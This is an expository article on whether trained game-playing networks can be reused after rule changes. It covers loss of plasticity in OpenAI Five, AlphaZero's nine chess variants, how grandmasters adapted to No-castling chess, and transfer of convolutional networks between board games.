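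OpenAI Five had encountered the same item in November 2018 without trouble. By then its engineers had raised team spirit to its maximum of 1, so the heroes shared their rewards fully. Berner and colleagues suspect that because the item changes hands so easily, rewards vary too much for the agent to learn a reliable value estimate. Sharing rewards would plausibly reduce this variation, because it no longer matters which teammate holds the item. The engineers had not planned the order in which they added things to the game and had assumed it made no difference, but for this item it did, and OpenAI Five's order worked better than Rerun's.

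### Loss of plasticity

Researchers have since studied loss of plasticity, a more general reason why an old network might end up weaker. In loss of plasticity, a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training on changing data. This differs from forgetting, in which a network does worse on things it used to know.

The controlled experiment most like the Rerun comparison is in image recognition. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The network learned to tell five classes apart, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the classes introduced so far. At each stage they compared it with a network of the same design and settings that began the stage from random weights. At first the older network did better, so its earlier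 learning helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower, even though it had made 4,000 passes over its training images and the fresh network only 200.

This removes most of the confounds in the OpenAI comparison, because the two networks differ only in their training history and the result is an average over 30 repetitions, whereas OpenAI trained one agent of each kind.

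Dohare and colleagues also tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. A simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk forward while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with nearly every change after that. In another test, they kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. The robot improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million it failed in every attempt. A reinforcement-learning agent's data change whenever its behaviour does, so it can lose plasticity even in a game whose rules never change.

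They saw similar changes inside these networks each time. Many units went dormant, producing almost no output whatever the input. A unit stuck at zero no longer learns anything useful, as in the surgery example. Other units became near-copies of one another, which left the network fewer distinct signals to combine. The weights also grew. An adjustment of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.5 by 2% but a weight of 5 by only 0.2%, so the same training changes a network with large weights less.

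Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets the least-used units. It sets their new weights just as OpenAI's engineers did when they widened a layer, so the network's output hardly changes. In the image experiment, it replaced only about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, which was enough to keep the old network from falling behind fresh ones. A penalty on large weights, like the last term in AlphaZero's training formula, also helped in many cases. The Adam optimiser, which both OpenAI Five and Rerun used, made the loss of learning ability worse.

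Later work has made the explanation less tidy. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation. After each round they measured how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually got slower at it, and the larger ones held out longer. The number of training blocks before the decline, each of five billion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed

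*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.83

where *P* is the number of weights outside the vocabulary table. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, with no switching.

None of the usual signs explained the decline. The share of dormant units stopped growing early in the 12-million-weight model, but the model kept getting worse. The weights of the 106-million-weight model shrank for a while just as it began to decline. *AltNet* (2025) also describes the precise cause as unknown. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to have derived two causes mathematically. One is a weakening of the gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change, which the paper proposes to counter with a method called Sample Weight Decay. But Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues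 (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still consider the causes unclear. They find that loss of plasticity in PPO depends heavily on how random the agent's actions are, at least for agents whose actions are continuous quantities such as the force on a joint, whereas Dota 2 agents choose their actions from a list.

Many current remedies, like continual backpropagation, put fresh random weights into the network. Some reset part or all of it at intervals and let it relearn from stored data, which temporarily lowers performance. *AltNet* describes a way to reduce this drop, in which an agent keeps several networks and resets one at a time. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to simulated control tasks and found that resets worked better alone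 than with layer normalization, which keeps a network's signals in range. In the noisiest and hardest settings, the main problem was unstable value estimates rather than a gradual loss of plasticity. If Berner and colleagues are right, the problem with Divine Rapier was a similar instability.

### Whether it explains OpenAI Five

No published study appears to have tested OpenAI Five for loss of plasticity, and evidence from other agents points both ways.

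*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines agents that, like OpenAI Five, learn from their own recent play. It compares agents that keep their weights when their tasks change with agents that start afresh after each change. For two kinds of change, the agents that kept their weights clearly did worse. When the set of tasks only grew, as Dota 2 mostly did for OpenAI Five, earlier training helped somewhat, but the agents coped less well with situations outside their training.

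Small rule changes may not reduce an agent's ability to learn. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a clear loss of plasticity in agents that cycled through ten Atari games, but none in agents that went through ten modes of a single game (Freeway or Space Invaders). A Dota 2 patch is closer to a new mode than to a new game. Dohare and colleagues note that the loss is often severe over many tasks but may not appear over a few, and OpenAI Five went through only three new versions of the game.

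There is evidence that starting from trained weights, known as a warm start, can hurt performance even when the task stays the same. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (Nikishin, Oh and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which first training a network on a random part of a dataset permanently hurt its performance on new examples. However, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes the loss in a later experiment on unchanging data as small.

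OpenAI Five may also have been accidentally protected from some loss of plasticity. Doubling its memory layer in August 2018 made 72% of the network's weights new, and later surgeries added a few more. The new weights would have restored some plasticity if the agent had already lost some, though it trained for another eight months after the doubling.

Nikishin and colleagues devised a test that could help settle the matter. They take an agent that has stopped improving, freeze the last layers of its network, *h*, and add two identical copies of a new random network, *g*₁ and *g*₂. The output becomes

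*h*(*x*) + *g*₁(*x*) − *g*₂(*x*)

Only *g*₁ learns in these last layers. The copies cancel at first, so the agent plays exactly as before, but it now has fresh weights to learn with. If it starts improving again, loss of plasticity was probably limiting its learning.

With new weights, an agent that had stalled completely on the Atari game Phoenix doubled its score. New weights made no difference on Assault, where the agent had reached a stage that required an action it had never needed before and was failing to discover this. OpenAI Five sometimes had the same trouble with new actions, so it could have been stuck either because its network had become less able to learn or because it hadn't discovered an action it needed. OpenAI could run the same test on a saved copy of the agent, although Nikishin and colleagues tried it only on a much smaller kind of network without a memory layer.

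Until someone does, the differences in settings and in practice on version 7.21 seem at least as likely an explanation as lost plasticity. Rerun also stopped after about a quarter as many weight updates as OpenAI Five. The robot on the unchanging floor also did well at first, so Rerun's result doesn't show whether a fresh network would have kept improving over ten months of training.

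## AlphaZero: a new network for each of nine chess variants

DeepMind's researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. For chess, shogi and Go, Silver and colleagues started each network from random weights and updated it 700,000 times, using 4,096 positions per update. The only setting they adjusted for each game was the random noise that makes the search try unlikely moves, which they scaled to the usual number of legal moves.

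Training a new network was quick because DeepMind used some 5,000 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the weights. The chess network overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours, and the shogi network overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two. In matches of 100 games, the finished networks beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. OpenAI needed 55 days to train Rerun, so it had a much stronger reason to look for a way to keep an old network.

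Plaat points out that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, so AlphaZero's generality lies in its method. Plaat also suspects that the network's structure contains some element of general learning, since one design worked for chess, shogi and Go. But these games differ so much that it would be surprising if a network trained on one could play another, so a game that differs from chess by a single rule is a fairer test of whether a trained network can play a different game.

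### Nine small changes to chess

Vladimir Kramnik wanted to change the rules of chess because top players had studied the openings so deeply with computers that some games ended before either player had left their home preparation. chess24 quoted an early idea of his, a ban on castling before the tenth move, which he thought would get rid of all the theory but hardly change the game. He later raised the subject with Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as he recounts in *Kramnik And AlphaZero*. He and Hassabis tested the nine rule changes below with Nenad Tomašev and Ulrich Paquet of DeepMind. In the table's fast games, AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move.

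| Variant | Change to the rules | Draws in 10,000 fast games | Value of a knight, in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | none | 8,820 | 3.05 |
| No-castling | no castling at all | 8,441 | 2.97 |
| No-castling (10) | no castling in the first ten moves | 9,002 | 3.14 |
| Pawn one square | pawns never move two squares | 8,891 | 2.95 |
| Stalemate=win | forcing stalemate wins the game | 8,606 | 2.95 |
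| Torpedo | pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 7,191 | 2.25 |
| Semi-torpedo | pawns may also move two squares from their third rank | 8,103 | 2.72 |
| Pawn-back | pawns may step back one square, as far as their starting rank | 9,160 | 2.65 |
| Pawn-sideways | pawns may also step one square sideways | 8,815 | 1.80 |
| Self-capture | players may capture their own pieces | 8,783 | 3.10 |

Tomašev and colleagues trained ten networks from random weights, one for classical chess and one for each variant. All ten used the same settings, which followed the journal account of AlphaZero, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Each network trained for one million updates on batches of 4,096 positions, about 4.1 billion positions in total. Training sampled each self-play position only 0.12 times on average, so each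 run must have generated roughly 34 billion positions. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to decades of human play within a day.

A million updates does not measure how much training a variant needs. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a later paper that trains a classical network for the same number of updates, calls this an "arbitrary training time". Tomašev and colleagues report how the ten networks play at the end of training, but not how quickly each one reached that level.

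They also had no established opponents for the variants, so they could not check how strong each network was. They thought it reasonable to assume that the networks were similarly strong, because most of the rule changes are minor. They also thought some networks could improve with settings better suited to the length of the games and the number of legal moves, but decided that this laborious tuning would not change their main conclusions. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the later journal version of the study, also presents equal quality of play as an assumption.

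If the assumption is wrong, some of the differences between variants may come from the networks rather than the rules. For example, Torpedo had the fewest draws, but a network that had not finished learning a harder game would also make more mistakes and draw less often.

### How the play changed

Besides the fast games, each network played 1,000 games against itself at one minute per move. The classical chess network drew 979 of these games, and the Torpedo network drew 894. The share of draws rose with thinking time in every variant. Tomašev and colleagues take this to suggest that all the variants are draws with perfect play and that some are simply harder to play. Undertrained networks would also produce this rise, since a longer search corrects more of their errors.

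The piece values in the table come from a very simple model that predicts the result of a game from the pieces on the board. For each type of piece the model takes the difference *d* between the two sides' numbers, multiplies it by a weight *w*, and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1:

predicted result = tanh(*w*₀ + *w*_pawn *d*_pawn + *w*_knight *d*_knight + …)

Tomašev and colleagues chose the piece weights that best fitted the results of the fast games, then divided them by the weight of a pawn. For classical chess this gives 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen, close to what chess books teach. In Pawn-sideways chess the same pieces are worth 1.8, 1.98, 2.99 and 5.92, because pawns are much more useful there. Giving up a knight for two pawns loses about one pawn in classical chess but gains a fifth of a pawn in Pawn-sideways, so a value estimate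 carried over from classical chess would have the wrong sign for this common exchange.

Some openings changed even more. In the Chigorin Defence (1. d4 d5 2. c4 Nc6), which classical players consider slightly inferior for Black, White won 197 of 1,000 fast games under classical rules and 720 under Pawn-sideways. White gets a long-term advantage and converts it slowly, with no quick tactic that a search could find in a few moves, so a program with classical weights would probably play into the opening without detecting the problem.

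The networks used the new moves often. At one minute per move, every game of Pawn-sideways included a sideways pawn move, and these were 12% of all moves. Players moved a pawn back in 97% of Pawn-back games and made at least one new two-square pawn move in 94% of Torpedo games. Self-captures occurred in 42% of Self-capture games, compared with 52.5% at one second per move. AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen pointlessly in positions it was already winning, because its training gave no extra reward for winning quickly. For the same reason, it often chose stalemate in Stalemate=win when checkmate was also possible, which inflates stalemate's 31% share of wins in that variant.

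OpenAI Five sometimes learned never to use a new action after a few clumsy attempts. These networks did not learn to avoid new moves, and training from scratch may have helped. When a network starts out equally clumsy with every move, a new move is at no disadvantage.

### How much opening knowledge carries over

To estimate how much opening theory a classical player would have to relearn, Tomašev and colleagues compared their networks' policies, without search, over each side's first ten moves.

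Their measure starts from the number of moves that a player would seriously consider. A legal move with a probability of 0.001 hardly counts as one. They therefore compute the entropy *H* of the policy **p** in a position, which is higher the more evenly the probability is spread, and define the number of candidate moves *m* from it:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

*m* = exp(*H*)

With natural logarithms, the unit of entropy is the nat. If three moves each have a probability of one third, *H* is log 3 and *m* is 3. If one move has a probability of 0.9 and another has 0.1, *m* is about 1.4.

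Now let **q** be the policy of a network trained on classical chess, and **p** that of a network trained on the variant. The combined policy **r** takes the higher of the two probabilities for each move, then rescales them so that they add up to 1:

*rᵢ* = max(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*) / Σⱼ max(*pⱼ*, *qⱼ*)

The number of additional moves the classical player has to consider is the number of candidates in the combined policy minus the number the classical player already had:

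additional = *m*(**r**) − *m*(**q**)

Suppose there are three legal moves, and the classical policy is **q** = (0.5, 0.5, 0) while the variant policy is **p** = (0, 0.5, 0.5). Taking the higher probability for each move gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and dividing by the sum, 1.5, gives **r** = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The combined policy has 3 candidates and the classical one has 2, so the classical player must consider 3 − 2 = 1 additional move, the third, which it had ignored. Being able to drop the first move does not reduce this number.

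The number of additional moves can be negative. If **q** = (0.5, 0.5) and **p** = (0.9, 0.1), the combined policy is about (0.64, 0.36), which has 1.92 candidates, so the classical player needs −0.08 additional moves. The player already considers both moves and only has to shift its preference. At the first move of Torpedo, the number is −1.8. The Torpedo network puts 66% of its probability on moving the queen's pawn two squares, which is also the classical network's most probable move, at 38%.

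Tomašev and colleagues wrongly state that **r** can never have more candidates than **p** and **q** put together, which would mean that a classical player at worst has to add all of the variant player's candidates. Suppose both policies give a probability of 0.5 to the same move, and each splits the remaining 0.5 evenly among ten moves to which the other gives zero. Each policy then has about 6.3 candidates, or 12.6 together, but the combined policy has 13.9. The paper's proof multiplies each policy's probability by its logarithm and takes the larger product, instead of multiplying the larger probability by its logarithm. The two results differ when both probabilities are small. The mistake invalidates the upper limit but doesn't affect the measured values.

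Those values average the number of additional moves at each half-move over 10,000 opening sequences generated from each variant's policy. After 20 half-moves, Pawn-sideways required the most additional moves, followed by Self-capture and Pawn one square. Stalemate=win required the fewest. The averages stay below about four moves for every variant, so by this measure a classical player would need to widen its choice only modestly.

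The averages follow different patterns as the opening goes on. For the first move, the Pawn one square network gives four one-square pawn moves a combined probability of 60%, while the classical network gives them 13%. The gap then shrinks as both sides develop their pieces. In Self-capture the gap slowly grows, perhaps partly because there are more sensible self-captures towards the middle of the game. The Stalemate=win average also drifts away from zero, presumably because some openings lead towards endings with a different result.

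This measure is incomplete. A classical player can have the right move among its candidates and still choose the wrong one, as the negative values show. It may also misjudge the resulting position, which the measure can't detect because it ignores the value estimate and uses only the policy.

A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, does respond to shifted preferences. It takes sequences of opening moves **s** from one policy and averages how much less likely they are under another:

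*D*(*p*‖*q*) = average over **s** from *p* of [log *p*(**s**) − log *q*(**s**)]

The divergence is infinite if *p* gives any probability to a move that is illegal under *q*. When a variant adds moves to chess, Tomašev and colleagues therefore took sequences from the classical network and computed their probability under the variant's network. When a variant removes moves, they took sequences from the variant's network and computed their probability under the classical one.

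| Variant | Source of the opening sequences | Divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Stalemate=win | classical | 2.59 |
| Self-capture | classical | 5.24 |
| Semi-torpedo | classical | 10.35 |
| Pawn-back | classical | 11.70 |
| Torpedo | classical | 11.89 |
| Pawn-sideways | classical | 24.23 |
| Stalemate=win | variant | 2.50 |
| No-castling (10) | variant | 7.17 |
| No-castling | variant | 13.19 |
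| Pawn one square | variant | 20.28 |

A divergence of 2.59 nats means that a typical classical opening is about 13 times less likely in Stalemate=win (e^2.59 ≈ 13). At 24.23 nats, it is about 33 billion times less likely in Pawn-sideways, which is equivalent to a factor of about 3.4 per half-move, compounded over 20 half-moves.

The value for No-castling is high for a variant that adds no new moves. One reason is the Berlin Defence, a solid reply to 1. e4 that the classical network strongly prefers as Black. White's main answer is to castle, so that line is impossible in No-castling, and the network had to learn many defences instead of relying on one. After 1. e4, the entropy of the next 20 half-moves is 23.72 nats in classical chess, equivalent to 20 billion equally likely lines, and 27.42 nats in No-castling, equivalent to 810 billion.

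Two networks trained on identical rules would also differ somewhat, because each starts from different random weights and plays different games. Tomašev and colleagues do not report a comparison between two classical networks, so it is unclear how much of each divergence comes from the rule change. The 2.5 nats for Stalemate=win may be mostly chance, since Kramnik saw hardly any effect on the opening in that variant. The 24 nats for Pawn-sideways are much harder to explain by chance.

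### What the study did not test

Tomašev and colleagues did not train the classical network further on any variant or have it play one. Their study therefore shows that retraining from scratch is enough to learn each variant, but not whether it was necessary or how much of the classical network could have been kept. They came closest to testing this in their count of additional moves, for which they looked up what the classical policy would do in positions from the variants.

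They could have run the missing test with little change to the software. AlphaZero's existing outputs cover the backward and sideways pawn moves as well as the two-square advance, and a self-capture is an ordinary move to an occupied square. The only obvious gap is in Torpedo, where those outputs would let a pawn that promotes with a two-square move become only a queen. No-castling would be even easier to test, because the classical network has played many positions in which neither side can castle, though seldom with all the pieces on their starting squares.

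The researchers trained a new network for each variant because they wanted to compare ten games on equal terms, and a network that started from classical weights might have kept playing classical openings. To study adaptation, they could have played the classical network against each variant's own network, then recorded how many updates the classical network needed to catch up. They could also have trained a single network on all ten sets of rules. Other researchers have run both kinds of experiment on other games.

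There is some evidence from chess itself, in a variant called Chess960 (also known as Fischer random or freestyle chess), which shuffles the pieces on the back rank into one of 960 arrangements and otherwise keeps almost the same rules. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests a network of 9 million weights that plays without search and learned from positions labelled by Stockfish instead of from self-play. It reached a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess in classical chess but, without retraining, only 1539 in Chess960. Within a single rating system, a player rated 515 points lower than an opponent scores about 5% against them. But these ratings come from two separate lists, and the Chess960 rating is based only on games against other programs.

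The larger network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) has 270 million weights. The researchers removed from its training data all positions that a player can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as those with three white queens. Their software did not block illegal moves, so they could test separately whether the network followed the rules and whether it played well.

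On ordinary positions, all of the network's moves were legal and 56% matched Stockfish's first choice. On Chess960 starting positions, 96% were legal and 23% matched. Part of the drop in matches arises because a starting position usually has several good moves, and 89% of the network's choices were still among Stockfish's top ten. In the strangest test, with as many as 15 white knights on the board, 90% of the moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's first choice. The network's knowledge of how the pieces move evidently carried over to unfamiliar positions better than its ability to choose good moves.

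AlphaZero's simulator already enforces the rules, so this kind of robustness would help it little. It would need good judgement in a new variant, and that seems to be what suffers. But AlphaZero searches before it moves, which neither of these networks does. Mészáros and colleagues found that their network was weaker in Chess960 than programs that search explicitly, though the gap was smaller in games against people on Lichess.

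### How people adapt to the same changes

Strong human players can play a variant like No-castling immediately. Luke McShane and Gawain Jones played the first No-castling match between grandmasters in London in December 2019, and a tournament in Chennai followed a month later. Kramnik thought players would adjust easily because they only have to leave out a rule. He expected endgames to keep their familiar patterns and the general advice about developing pieces and protecting the king to remain valid. Most concrete openings would stop working, and he guessed players would need decades to develop new ones to the same depth, even with engines.

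He was less confident about Pawn-sideways. In *New AlphaZero Paper Explores Chess Variants*, Doggers quotes him as saying that its principles "remain somewhat mysterious" even after he had studied AlphaZero's games. Many of the moves looked like mistakes to him because they would be mistakes in classical chess. This is consistent with the divergences, which are largest for that variant. His difficulty also shows that people do not adapt to every small rule change within minutes.

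People carry over old habits as well. Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to analyse a blitz game from Chennai between Arjun Kalyan and D. Gukesh. On his fourth move Kalyan brought a knight to f3, one of the most natural moves in classical chess. AlphaZero rated it better to keep that square free for a pawn, which would help to shelter the king. Each player then missed a good moment to start walking his king out of the centre, which takes several moves without castling. Kramnik seems to have adapted better. In a blitz game against Boris Gelfand, he answered the first move by pushing his rook's pawn two squares, which AlphaZero also rates as strong in this variant. But he had an advantage, having studied many of AlphaZero's games.

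Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, still beat Kramnik 2.5–1.5 in a four-game No-castling match in Dortmund in July 2021. He told an interviewer that he felt "very uncomfortable", ChessBase reported. According to *Anand Beats Kramnik In No Castling Match*, all four games began with 1. c4, and Black gave the same reply in the first three. Neither player seems to have searched widely for new openings, which is understandable in a short match.

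The share of decisive games, those that one side wins, gives a rough idea of how often people make mistakes. In Chennai it was 89%. In Dortmund it was only 25%, which Ahmed (2021), in *Vishy Anand wins No-Castling World Masters against Kramnik*, considered close to normal for classical chess. Only 32 of AlphaZero's 1,000 one-minute games without castling were decisive, so removing castling still leaves the game very drawish. The players in Chennai were making mistakes that a trained network avoids. But some of their games were blitz, in which people make many mistakes anyway, so we can't tell from the 89% how many of the mistakes came from removing castling.

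Chess960 takes away more of a player's preparation, because nobody can memorise openings for 960 starting positions. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* estimates how much opening knowledge players have from where they depart from known openings in archived games. Classical skill still seems to carry over well at the top. *Magnus Carlsen Hits 2900 As Freestyle Chess Introduces New Ratings* reports that Carlsen, a former world champion in classical chess, won all nine of his games at a large Chess960 tournament. Six of his opponents were among the 50 best players in the world. Mehmet Ismail, a game theorist, rated the performance at 3191, above Fabiano Caruana's 3096 in a celebrated classical tournament in 2014.

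One player's results are weak evidence about players in general. Research on memory may help explain why skill would carry over to shuffled positions. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, combined earlier studies in which people tried to recall randomised material from their own field, such as shuffled chess positions. Experts remembered it better than novices, though the correlation between skill and recall was only moderate. Sala and Gobet see this as support for the theory that experts store many small patterns, some of which still turn up by chance in a shuffled position. If so, a Chess960 player could still use much of what they know when the position as a whole is unfamiliar, although these studies tested recall rather than how well people play.

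Learning a variant may also harm a person's classical play, much as a network can forget an old task while learning a new one. A Lichess post quotes a player who blamed the three-check variant for weeks of bad form. Another player said that Chess960 helps people deal with unfamiliar positions. These are only anecdotes, and expert players disagree about such effects.

This evidence makes it hard to compare how people and networks adapt. Tournament players are all equally new to the variant, so they could all play much worse than usual without changing the rankings. A better test would use the variant's own network to measure how much each move worsens the player's position, both in a player's first games and after some practice. The same test would work for an AlphaZero network trained on classical chess in its first games without castling.

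## Moving a trained network to another board game

DeepMind's study of nine chess variants trained a new network for each variant, so it left open whether an old network is useful under new rules. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) tested this on other board games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. They trained networks by AlphaZero's method and moved them to variants and to different games. They then played each transferred network, both before and after fine-tuning, against one trained only on the new game.

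### Why most networks fit only one board

Rigaux and Kashima (2024) point out in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation* that a network trained to play Go on a 19×19 board cannot play on a 13×13 board. Most networks of this type begin with convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones, and the fully connected layers are usually the obstacle.

In a fully connected layer, every output has a separate weight for every input. A layer that receives one number for each point of a 9×9 board and scores a move at each point therefore needs 81 × 81 = 6,561 weights. A 13×13 board would require 169 × 169 = 28,561, and the old weights provide no way to fill in the rest. What the layer learned about one corner also doesn't help with the others, because they have their own weights.

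A convolutional layer slides a small window over the board and applies the same weights at every position. If the window is three squares by three, with weights of 1 along the middle row and 0 elsewhere, the layer outputs a 3 wherever three of a player's stones are side by side. The same weights work on a board of any size.

Soemers and colleagues used a fully convolutional network, in which the layer that scores the moves is also convolutional. It produces a grid of scores as large as the board, so a larger board gets more scores. The value estimate has to be a single number, so they used global pooling, which reduces a grid of any size to a fixed-size summary, such as its average. The layers that follow can therefore stay the same when the board size changes. Their Hex network has 222,464 weights on every board from 7×7 to 19×19.

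The design did not make the networks weaker. In a separate comparison of many designs, fully convolutional networks with global pooling were among the strongest in most games. The researchers trained each network for 24 hours, then used it to guide a search of 40 simulated continuations per move against an untrained search that simulated 800 per move.

### Matching inputs and outputs

Two games can also differ in what their grids represent. For example, a grid that marks bishops in chess has no counterpart in Go. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) describes software that generates the grids, called channels in the paper, so researchers don't have to design them by hand for each game. The software works from descriptions in Ludii, a library that had over 500 board games at the time and describes them all in one common language.

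Because the games follow the same conventions, a program can work out which channels of two games correspond. Many match directly, such as the channel that marks where the last move ended. For pieces, the program looks for the same name in both games. If there is none, it counts the edits needed to turn one piece's written rules into another's. There are no partial matches, and the program ignores the goal of each game, so a player's stones in Hex correspond to a player's stones in Go.

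Call a channel of the old game *i* and its match in the new game *j*. The network's first layer has a set of weights Θ linking each input channel to each of its outputs *k*, and the program copies them across:

Θ_new(*k*, *j*) = Θ_old(*k*, *i*) for every *k*

If the two games differed only in the order of their channels, the first layer would produce exactly the same output as before, and the rest of the network would work unchanged. OpenAI's surgery aimed to preserve outputs in the same way. Transfer between two different games doesn't guarantee this. It relies on the assumption that similar pieces should have similar weights, which may not hold.

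The program drops channels that exist only in the old game. It gives a new channel without a match random weights, or zeros if the network will play without further training. One old channel can also supply weights for several new ones. For example, moving from Minishogi, a version of Shogi for a 5×5 board, to Shogi adds four types of piece and therefore eight input channels (four for each player). The program can fill these by copying weights from Minishogi pieces. The copies do not interfere because a square holds only one piece at a time.

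The program must also match the two games' output channels. In placement games such as Go and Hex, where a move puts a piece on the board, one channel covers every ordinary move. Movement games such as chess and shogi use 49 channels, one for each combination of seven horizontal and seven vertical distances. Distances of three or more squares in the same direction are grouped together, so different moves can share an output, and only the tree search can then distinguish them. When a network moves from a placement game to a movement game, the program copies the single channel 49 times. In the opposite direction, it keeps only the channel for moves that start and end on the same square. Movement games rarely use that channel, so the network loses nearly all it learned about choosing moves.

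### The tests

Soemers and colleagues chose nine games with two to six variants each. They trained a network on each variant for 20 hours, using 8 GPUs and 80 processor cores, then transferred it to every other variant of the same game, for a total of 150 tests. In each test, the transferred network played 300 games against the new variant's own network, then trained on the new variant for another 20 hours and played that network again. Both sides searched 800 continuations per move.

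With no further training, the moved network won more than half the time in 25 of the 150 tests, all of which transferred it to a larger board. After fine-tuning, it scored above 55% in 80 tests, between 45% and 55% in 54, and below 45% in 16. Chance can shift a result near 50% by about six points in 300 games, so the middle group is best treated as showing no difference.

A fine-tuned network had trained for 40 hours in total, while its opponent had trained for only 20. The researchers did not train any network on the new variant for 40 hours. Their results therefore show how starting from old weights compares with starting from random ones, but not whether an hour of training on the old game helps as much as an hour on the new one.

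The table gives examples from these tests and from a further set between different games.

| Change | Old game → new game | Win rate, zero-shot | Win rate, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger board | Breakthrough, 8×8 → 10×10 | 77% | 93% |
| Smaller board | Breakthrough, 10×10 → 8×8 | 0.3% | 64% |
| Smaller board | Diagonal Hex, 19×19 → 11×11 | 0% | 0% |
| Board shape | Breakthrough, hexagonal → 8×8 square | 0% | 95% |
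| Rule | Hex → Misère Hex | 0% | 98% |
| Rule | Misère Hex → Hex | 0% | 45% |
| Game | Gomoku → Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Game | Minishogi → Shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Game | Shogi → Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Game | Diagonal Hex → Hex, both 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

### A different board

Breakthrough is a race to get one piece to the far side of the board. A network trained for 20 hours on the 8×8 board, with no training on the 10×10 board, won 77% of its 10×10 games against a network trained for 20 hours on that larger board. Games on a large board last longer, and each move takes the network and the game software more time, so the network completes fewer rounds of training in the same number of hours.

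On the largest boards, some opponents had learned too little to be a useful test. In Hex, where each player tries to connect their own two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones, networks from 9×9 and 11×11 boards won every game on the 19×19 board. This mainly shows that 20 hours of training from random weights was not enough for their opponents on a board that size.

Networks transferred to a smaller board usually played badly at first. The 10×10 Breakthrough network won one game in 300 on the 8×8 board, but 64% after fine-tuning. Breakthrough networks transferred between square and hexagonal boards won at most 3% of their games before fine-tuning, but afterwards only two of the 18 transfers won less than 45%. A network that loses nearly every game in a new variant can still be a better starting point for training than random weights.

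### A different rule

Misère Hex inverts the goal of Hex, so the player who joins their two sides loses. On the same 11×11 board, the network trained on each game lost all 300 games it played of the other. Both networks searched with the correct rules, but they had learned to value wins in the new game as losses.

Twenty hours later, the former Hex network won 98% of its Misère games. Knowing which stones will end up connected is useful whether a player wants the connection or not, so much of the network may have needed little change. The former Misère network won only 45% of its Hex games, so its earlier training did not help. Soemers and colleagues do not explain the difference. If 20 hours was too short to learn Misère Hex well, that would account for both results, since the Misère network would have been an easy opponent and would have learned little that helped at Hex.

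They also tried a gentler rule change in Broken Line, where players make diagonal lines. Networks trained to make lines of five and lines of six did almost equally well at each other's version without retraining, winning 50% and 47%. But after fine-tuning, every result in this game fell between 46% and 51%, even when networks moved between quite different boards. That would happen if most games were draws, so results from Broken Line may not reveal a difference.

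### A different game

Zero-shot win rates between different games were mostly close to 0%. The most impressive exception was the transfer from Minishogi to Shogi, with a 97% win rate, but the opponent, a network trained on Shogi, was probably very weak. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has one type of piece and doesn't return captured pieces to the board, won 53% against the same opponent. The Shogi network had trained for twenty hours on eight GPUs, a tiny fraction of the hardware that AlphaZero used, and this was evidently too little training to play such a large game well.

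Fine-tuning worked well between games in which players try to make a line. Players need five stones in a row to win Gomoku and six to win Connect6, where they place two stones per turn. The Gomoku network won 95% of its Connect6 games after fine-tuning, and 93% when the researchers trained it again.

A moved network kept the width of its old layers and could be larger than its opponent, so many of these networks were trained again with equal widths. After this change, the score of a network moved from Squava to Connect6 fell from 94% to 41%. The original network had been only slightly larger than its opponent, so much of that drop may be due to chance in training. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 300 evaluation games don't measure how much results vary between runs.

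### When old weights do harm

Negative transfer means an agent learns more slowly, or ends up weaker, when it starts from old weights than when it starts from random ones. Severe cases were rare in the 150 tests between variants, with only five final win rates below 25%. Nine of the 16 win rates below 45% came from moving a network to a smaller board of the same game.

The worst cases of transfer between games were from Diagonal Hex to Hex. Diagonal Hex counts only diagonal links between cells, while Hex counts only cells that share an edge. Soemers and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too different for the old weights to help. They also note that ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, so the value estimate is initially based partly on results that cannot happen. In self-play such an error can last, because it also affects the games from which the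 network learns.

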